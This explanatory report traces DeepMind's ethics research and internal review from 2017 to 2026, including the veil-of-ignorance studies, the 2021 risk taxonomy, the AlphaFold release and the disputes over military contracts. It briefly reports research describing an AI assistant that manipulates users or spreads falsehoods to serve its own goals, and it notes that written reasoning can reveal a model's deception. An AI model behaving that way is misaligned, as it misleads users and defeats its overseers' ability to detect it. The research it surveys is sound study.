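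In the third work, *In conversation with Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel ask which norms should govern conversations between people and chatbots, and how those norms might vary with the kind of discussion. Atoosa Kasirzadeh was then at the University of Edinburgh, though she had also been affiliated with DeepMind the year before.

### The veil of ignorance as an experiment

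Gabriel had guessed at what people would choose behind the veil of ignorance. Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, including Gabriel, tested this in five online studies with 2,508 participants, reported in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice* (2023). The eight authors came from DeepMind and Oxford's psychology department.

Each participant joined a group of four players who harvested trees for a cash bonus. Some players had fields full of trees and others had very few. An AI assistant would help with the harvest, and the participant had to choose one of two principles for it:

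- collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping the players who already had the best fields;
- collect trees for the most disadvantaged players.

Half of the design was the veil. Some participants chose before they learned which field they had, while the control group already knew.

In the first study, the odds of choosing to help the worst-off were about nine times as high behind the veil as in the control group, but the study was small and the margin of error ran from about three times to 38 times. In the two largest studies, with about 890 people each, the odds were 2.6 and 2.2 times as high. In one of these, instead of reading a description of the harvest, participants played a video game in which they moved a figure around and gathered the trees themselves.

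The researchers then gave participants a new field at random and asked them to choose again. Some who had voted to help the worst-off now had a good field and would gain by switching. In the second study, 66% of those who had chosen behind the veil stuck with their choice, compared with 30% of the control group. Participants behind the veil also mentioned fairness more often when explaining their choices. In the first study, such remarks predicted participants' choices far better than their political views or attitudes to risk did.

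Two of the results complicate this account. When the researchers labelled the options only "Principle A" and "Principle B" and showed the outcomes as bar charts, the veil had no significant effect on the choice, so the effect seems to depend partly on the wording. In another study they told participants that the other players were computer programs, which had been true all along, and the veil still made people more likely to help the worst-off. It is hard to see what anyone would owe a computer program, so some participants may have been following a habit of fairness or protecting themselves against a bad draw.

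The game also tested only part of Rawls's idea. It hid people's fields from them but not their moral beliefs, and in Gabriel's version, hiding those beliefs is largely what stops people from imposing their views on others. The stakes were small, with a maximum harvest bonus of £1.50, and at least four of the studies recruited only people living in the UK. Weidinger and colleagues acknowledge that they offered just two principles, that other cultures might choose differently, and that no experiment can settle which principles are right. Still, the studies suggest that the veil is a workable way of asking people to choose principles. Gabriel and Franklin later suggested in *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?* that a method centred on impartial deliberation could help identify principles for AI.

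### The 2021 list of language-model risks

Other work by the same researchers started from harms. The most influential example is *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021). Language models learn from large amounts of text to predict which words come next. All 23 authors gave DeepMind as an affiliation, and three also gave a university. They included Legassick, Gabriel and several technical safety researchers, so the project was company-wide. It ran from autumn 2020 to summer 2021, ending more than a year before the release of ChatGPT.

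The report sorts 21 risks into six areas. Several of its examples involve GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020.

| Area | Risks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, exclusion and toxicity | 4 | GPT-3 linked "Muslim" with "terrorist" in 23% of test cases |
| Information hazards | 3 | The chatbot Lee Luda revealed names, addresses and bank account numbers from its training data |
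| Misinformation | 3 | A medical chatbot built on GPT-3 advised a fictitious patient to commit suicide |
| Malicious uses | 4 | A student's fake blog post, written with GPT-3, reached the top of the site Hacker News |
| Human-computer interaction | 3 | People told a human-like chatbot more private information than a machine-like one |
| Automation, access and the environment | 4 | Automated writing could undermine parts of the creative economy |

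Weidinger and colleagues also explain where the risks come from, because the cause often suggests a remedy. If a model leaks a phone number it memorised in training, developers can prevent this by removing such data beforehand. But a model may also correctly infer someone's sexuality from their writing when its training data contained nothing about that person, so developers would have to prevent the inference itself.

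Falsehoods are harder to prevent because a model learns which sentences are likely, and a likely sentence need not be true. A model trained on the true sentences "Leila owns a car" and "Max owns a cat" may rate "Leila owns a cat" as quite probable. The authors add that a model that is right 99% of the time could do more harm than one that is right half the time, because people would come to rely on the more accurate one. Remedies can also backfire. A filter meant to protect a group may end up silencing it, since tools for detecting toxic language wrongly flag African American English more often than other English.

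The paper acknowledged several omissions. It did not weigh the benefits of language models, and it barely discussed harms from training them, such as poor working conditions for the people who label data. It also excluded models that combine text with images, and any risk that depended on abilities several years away. These exclusions were reasonable in 2021, but they soon made the list of risks out of date.

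The report marks each risk as either observed or anticipated. It marks all four malicious uses as anticipated, and at least two have since occurred. Since 2024 OpenAI has reported banning accounts that used its models in covert influence campaigns, for example to write articles and social media comments. In January 2024 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre judged that all types of cyber attacker were already using AI to varying degrees. It expected the near-term threat to come from better versions of existing techniques.

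Other researchers have made heavy use of the list. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of published AI risks, used a later version as the starting point for its own classification, partly because that version and its related papers were among the most cited in its review. These citations are not evidence that DeepMind changed a model because of the list.

### Who is missing from the room

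Several papers are about whose experience AI researchers overlook. In *Decolonial AI* (2020), Shakir Mohamed (DeepMind), Marie-Therese Png (University of Oxford) and William Isaac (DeepMind) draw on theories of how colonial patterns of power outlast colonial rule. They argue that such patterns recur in AI, and that studying them can help researchers foresee harm to vulnerable people. Mohamed had similarly complained in a 2018 blog post, quoted by Gabriel and Ghazavi, that AI researchers "consider our work to be universally beneficial, needed and welcomed".

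The three authors propose three tactics. Researchers should build criticism of their own assumptions into their technical work, which the paper calls a critical technical practice. They should practise "reverse tutelage", in which people at the centre of power learn from those at its edges. And they should renew "affective and political communities", the ties of feeling and solidarity that let people act together. The paper's diagnosis is stronger than its remedies, because a laboratory could adopt all three tactics sincerely and still not know which project to cancel.

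Tomasev, Kay and two colleagues, including Mohamed, published *Fairness for Unobserved Characteristics* in 2021. All four worked at DeepMind. They observe that most methods for checking whether an algorithm is fair compare how it treats different groups, which requires a record of the relevant characteristic, often race or legal gender. These methods don't work for sexual orientation and gender identity, which are often missing from the data or impossible to measure, and which many people have good reason to keep private. They call for methods that do not need this information, and for more involvement of queer communities in research.

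Tomasev and Mohamed also contributed to *AI for social good* (2020), a paper in Nature Communications. It offers guidelines for AI researchers who work with charities and other specialists on social problems, and recommends clear goals, long partnerships, and simple methods when they are enough. The paper fits the last of the unit's six research themes, on AI and the world's challenges, but the unit can claim little of the credit because most of the more than 20 authors were outside DeepMind.

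Birhane, Isaac and colleagues argue in *Power to the People?* (2022) that involving the public brings its own problems. Isaac, Gabriel and Mohamed were at DeepMind, three other authors were at Google, and Abeba Birhane was at the Mozilla Foundation and University College Dublin. They review the history of participation and three cases of it in AI, and warn that as the practice becomes fashionable, people need to ask who mainly benefits. One could ask this about the RSA's citizens' jury, which made demands that DeepMind never publicly adopted.

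## Ethics work inside Google DeepMind, 2022 to 2026

By 2022 DeepMind no longer presented its ethics researchers as a separate unit, but its ethicists now sat on the Institutional Review Committee, an internal body that met every two weeks to assess the company's research projects, papers and collaborations. DeepMind had never announced a role in reviewing its own projects for the Ethics & Society unit.

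### The review committee and AlphaFold

*How our principles helped define AlphaFold's release*, by five DeepMind staff (Kavukcuoglu, Kohli and colleagues, 2022), is the fullest public account of the committee. Its rotating members included machine learning researchers, ethicists, safety experts, engineers, security experts and policy staff. DeepMind's written Operating Principles listed things it would not pursue, including weapons, and technologies that would probably do more harm than good.

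The post's main example is AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein. As DeepMind prepared for a 2020 assessment of such systems, it began to ask what might go wrong if it released AlphaFold, and consulted more than 30 outside experts in fields including biosecurity, bioethics and human rights. The experts thought AlphaFold would not make it much easier to do harm with proteins, because many practical obstacles remained. Many of the experts argued strongly for free access.

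DeepMind had considered leaving out AlphaFold's low-confidence predictions, but biologists persuaded it to keep them and label them clearly so that users could judge which ones to trust. Other experts urged DeepMind to give extra help to neglected fields, and it formed a partnership with a non-profit working on Chagas disease. The committee then endorsed releasing two papers, the source code and a free database, which had grown to over 200 million protein structures by September 2022.

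This is better evidence of influence than anything on record for the unit. But AlphaFold was an easy case, since most of the advice favoured a release that would also bring DeepMind great credit. Kavukcuoglu and colleagues write that reviewers regularly suggested research or applications "to change or slow". They mention no veto and no project that the committee stopped, though it may have stopped some privately.

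### The merger and the Responsibility and Safety Council

In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory. In *Announcing Google DeepMind*, Hassabis (2023) told staff the merger would speed up progress and help them build more capable systems "safely and responsibly". The Responsibility and Safety Council handled internal review in the merged company. Google DeepMind's website named the council's co-chairs as Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, the vice-president for responsibility. A second council, led by Shane Legg, dealt with extreme risks from future AGI.

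The Responsibility and Safety Council has a clearer claim to the power to block a release. The February 2025 version of Google's Frontier Safety Framework covers models that reach listed levels of dangerous ability, for example in cyber attacks. Google may put such a model on general release only after a suitable governance body has accepted the argument that it is safe, and the framework lists the council as one such body. On paper, the council can therefore hold back a product, but only over a short list of severe dangers, and its members work for Google.

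Google DeepMind publishes safety test results for its main models. It has not published a record of the council's decisions, so nobody outside the company can tell how often the council has refused or delayed a project.

The merger also changed the standard for review. The council judges work against Google's AI principles, which Google can rewrite. It did so in 2025, dropping its commitment not to pursue AI for weapons.

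### Testing more than the model

The ethics researchers kept publishing after the merger. In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023), Weidinger and colleagues turned from listing harms, as they had in 2021, to testing for them. A sociotechnical evaluation treats an AI system together with the people and institutions that use it or are affected by it. The paper divides testing into three layers, which are easiest to follow with a single harm such as misinformation:

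- **Capability.** How often does the model produce false statements when testers prompt it?
- **Human interaction.** Do people who use the product believe those statements, and do they act on them?
- **Systemic impact.** What happens to public knowledge, or to trust in the news, once millions of people use the product?

A good score in the first layer does not guarantee a good result in the others. A model that rarely makes mistakes may still mislead people badly if its manner leads them to stop checking its answers, while frequent mistakes may do little damage in a product whose users expect them.

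Weidinger and colleagues then surveyed existing tests and found that most stopped at the first layer. Many kinds of harm had few tests or none, and tests for images, audio and video were less developed than those for text. The researchers proposed that model developers take most of the responsibility for testing capabilities, while product companies, public authorities and wider society take on more of the other layers. This is sensible, since no laboratory can observe a whole society. But outsiders can do their share only if companies give them data on how people use the products, and the framework cannot compel companies to do so.

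### Four parties to alignment

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) is a book-length report with more than 50 authors, led by Gabriel, Arianna Manzini and Geoff Keeling. It defines an advanced assistant as an AI agent that people talk to in ordinary language and that plans and carries out tasks for them. In a 2020 paper, Gabriel had asked which values an AI system should follow. The 2024 report covers whose claims an assistant must balance, and lists four parties: the assistant itself, the user, the developer and society.

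An assistant is misaligned, on this account, if it unduly favours one party over another. The report lists six ways this can happen:

| Favoured party | Party that loses | What it might look like |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | User | It manipulates the user to pursue a goal of its own |
| Assistant | Society | It spreads falsehoods because doing so serves its goal |
| User | Society | It helps the user to harass or defraud other people |
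| Developer | User | It steers the user towards the developer's paid services |
| Developer | Society | It makes money for the developer and leaves the public with the costs |
| Society | User | It restricts the user's freedom too much for a collective goal |

The two rows about the developer are the most interesting, because the lead authors worked for one, Google DeepMind. By this definition, an assistant that did exactly what its company wanted would still be misaligned if it exploited its users. The weak point is the word "unduly". Every commercial assistant has to earn money somehow, and the scheme does not specify how much steering is too much.

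Gabriel and Keeling took up that problem in *A matter of principle?* (2025), probably the group's most substantial philosophical work since then. They criticise two popular targets for alignment, following the user's intentions and being "helpful, honest and harmless". They argue that both leave too much open when several parties make competing claims, and that neither explains why the people affected should accept the result. They propose that AI systems follow principles chosen through a fair process. These principles would vary by setting, so a medical assistant and a sales assistant might have different obligations to their users. Most of the difficulty then lies in designing the process, including deciding who takes part and what happens when a company dislikes the outcome.

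### Military use

The hardest dispute of the period was about Google's contracts with armed forces. Neither the researchers' frameworks nor the published review rules gave ethicists a say over the company's contracts. The dispute goes back to the 2014 sale of DeepMind to Google, when DeepMind's founders reportedly obtained a promise that Google would not use their technology for military or surveillance purposes. The sale contract is not public, so the promise's exact wording and legal force are unknown.

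In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against the company's work on Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage, and Google let the contract lapse, according to Tom's Hardware. That June Google published AI principles that ruled out weapons. In July DeepMind and its three founders signed a pledge, organised by the Future of Life Institute, not to take part in or support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. The pledge was narrower than the condition reportedly set in 2014, because it still allowed military work in which a person makes the decision to kill.

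By 2024, some staff believed that Google was breaking the spirit of these promises. Nearly 200 people at Google DeepMind signed a letter asking the company to drop its contracts with military organisations, according to TIME's *Workers at Google DeepMind Push Company to Drop AI Military Contracts* (2024). They also wanted a new governance body to keep DeepMind's technology away from military clients, which suggests they did not trust the existing bodies to do so.

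Google moved the other way in February 2025, when it removed the commitment on weapons from its AI principles. Hassabis announced the new version with James Manyika, a Google senior vice-president and former fellow of the unit. They argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together on national security. The remaining principles call for human oversight and respect for international law and human rights. A reviewer could cite these to object to a particular weapon, but no longer had a rule against weapons in general.

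Months later, in July 2025, the Pentagon signed agreements with Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million, for prototype AI tools. Biddle obtained the paperwork through a lawsuit and reported in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) that the uses under discussion ranged from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting".

In February 2026 Google withdrew from a $100 million drone swarm programme, apparently because of an internal ethics review. Google cited a lack of resources, but internal records seen by Bloomberg showed that the withdrawal followed an ethics review, Tom's Hardware reported. This is the clearest known case of ethics review affecting Google's military work. The public learned of the review only through a leak, and the coverage does not identify the reviewers, so it is unclear whether the Responsibility and Safety Council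 or the ethics researchers were responsible.

Two months later Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". About 600 employees had signed a letter to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, urging him to refuse, and The Next Web reported that Google signed the agreement a day after they sent the letter. Anthropic had declined similar terms earlier in the year because it wanted explicit restrictions.

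Accounts of the safeguards differ. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) relays a BBC report that the agreement limits domestic mass surveillance and requires human oversight of autonomous weapons, including the selection of targets. The Next Web calls these guardrails advisory and adds that the government can ask Google to adjust the models' safety settings. The Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* quotes a clause that gives Google no right "to control or veto lawful government operational decision-making". Google could complain if it thought a lawful operation violated the safeguards, but it is not clear that it could do more. The full text would help settle this, but in September Biddle was still waiting for the government to release Google's classified-network contract.

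In its defence, Google said it was providing access to its commercial models on standard terms, which it called a responsible way to support national security. It said it remained committed to the view that nobody should use AI for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without "appropriate human oversight".

In May, UK staff asked Google DeepMind to recognise two unions, the Communication Workers Union and Unite. AFP's *Google DeepMind UK staff move to unionise over military AI use* (2026) reported that they wanted to stop the Israeli and US militaries from using Google's AI. Nolan (2026) noted in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* that theirs would be the first union at a leading AI laboratory anywhere. A union can bargain and strike, which gives it leverage that advisers and ethicists lack.

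Others left, including Alex Turner, a researcher who had campaigned against the deal from inside. In July he published a long account, *Why I Left Google DeepMind*. He had drafted limits and oversight rules for government contracts in his own time, and he complains that Google never evaluated them. He also writes that Hassabis insisted Google's AI principles "haven't changed", which can be true only of the principles as they stood after February 2025.

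Two more researchers resigned in October. Andreas Kirsch told the BBC that Google's oversight of military and classified work was not meaningful or sufficient. Sofia Liguori, who joined in 2023 to work on electricity grids, had stopped working the day after Google announced the Pentagon deal. In her resignation letter, she urged colleagues to "stay human" (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). Google told the BBC that it checks public-sector contracts against its AI principles and acceptable-use rules, and that employees have ways to raise concerns. Staff who objected to the contract had used several of those ways, but it remained in place.

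### The reorganisations of 2024 and 2026

Google also changed where it wanted responsibility staff to work. In January 2024 it was restructuring its Responsible Innovation team, a small group that checked projects against the AI principles and had just lost its leader. The team was part of Global Affairs, Google's public policy and lobbying division, according to a report carried by the technology news site OODA Loop.

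In April 2024 Pichai announced in *Building for our AI future* that the Responsible AI teams in Google Research would join Google DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". He wrote that this and related moves would clarify who was accountable and strengthen the "feedback loop between models, products, and users". Suleyman had made a similar case for putting the 2017 unit inside DeepMind.

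In August 2026, after a change of leadership at Google DeepMind, Google decided to move a team in the opposite direction. On 5 August, Pichai and Hassabis (2026) told staff in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Hassabis would stop running Google DeepMind and become its chair and the chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the first-named author of the AlphaFold post, took over and would report to Pichai. Kavukcuoglu is based in California, and three engineers told Fortune (2026) that power was shifting there from London. One called the change a "small step, but gradually continuing the trend".

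Later that month The Wall Street Journal reported that Google would move its AI responsibility team of about 90 people out of Google DeepMind and into Global Affairs. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) dated the move to early September. The team tested models for nuclear, biological and chemical risks and studied how people interact with chatbots, including the psychological effects.

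Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* summarises the staff's objections as the Journal reported them. Team members feared that their research would become less independent and that threats would be harder to detect. They also expected to see less of the Gemini developers' work, and so to miss questions they should be asking. Some asked to transfer to research teams that were staying in Google DeepMind, and Google refused.

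Google answered that many of its teams work on safety, and that bringing the responsibility teams together was "strengthening their ability to inform safety for our models and products". This may be partly right, because a team outside the laboratory does not answer to the managers whose models it tests, which can make it more independent. But Global Affairs exists to represent Google's interests to governments, so it is an odd place for an independent team. Pichai's reasons for the 2024 move also count against this one, and Google did not explain in its published reply why being close to the models had become less important.

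Public accounts describe the team by its duties and do not name its members, so it is not known whether the ethics researchers moved too. Research on the psychological effects of chatbots overlaps with the work of Gabriel, Weidinger and their colleagues, so some of them may have moved, but they could equally have been in the research teams that stayed.

### The DeepMind Institute

On 16 September 2026, within weeks of that move, Legg, Hassabis and Manyika launched the DeepMind Institute to publish ideas about AGI and its effects on society. Legg is its managing editor. Curi (2026) reported in *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI* that the institute is meant to make academic research accessible to the public and to show a range of views. The founders wrote that its contributors "will not always agree" and would probably change their minds as evidence came in.

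The first essays covered several questions the unit had taken on in 2017. Julian Jacobs and Alex Imas assessed eleven policies for coping with economic disruption. Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan argued that developers should preserve people's ability to read an AI model's written reasoning, because it can reveal deception. Hassabis proposed a way to test the most advanced models. Stephen Cave, who led the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge when it became one of the unit's first partners, wrote about what sort of utopia to aim for. None of the launch essays was about military use.

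The DeepMind Institute has a narrower purpose than the unit had. Legassick and Harding wanted the unit to help technologists put ethics into practice and to inform society, and the first aim at least pointed towards DeepMind's own engineers. The institute describes itself as a platform for publishing and discussing ideas. It calls its essays "conversation starters" and says they should not be read as Google's official view. This disclaimer gives authors some freedom to depart from company policy, and it also means that Google need not act on their recommendations.

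The two are harder to compare on openness. The institute accepts work from outside researchers, and its authors sign their essays. The unit also had outside fellows and gave grants, and it promised to disclose whom it funded and not to influence the results. The institute's home page has no similar promise and does not explain how the editors choose what to publish. An essay criticising the Pentagon contract would be a good test of the range of views they will accept.

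The institute's founders, Legg, Hassabis and Manyika, are executives and have much more power than the unit's leaders, Harding and Legassick, who had to persuade executives to act. The founders could act on a good argument themselves, but the institute has no announced authority over a model, a release or a contract.
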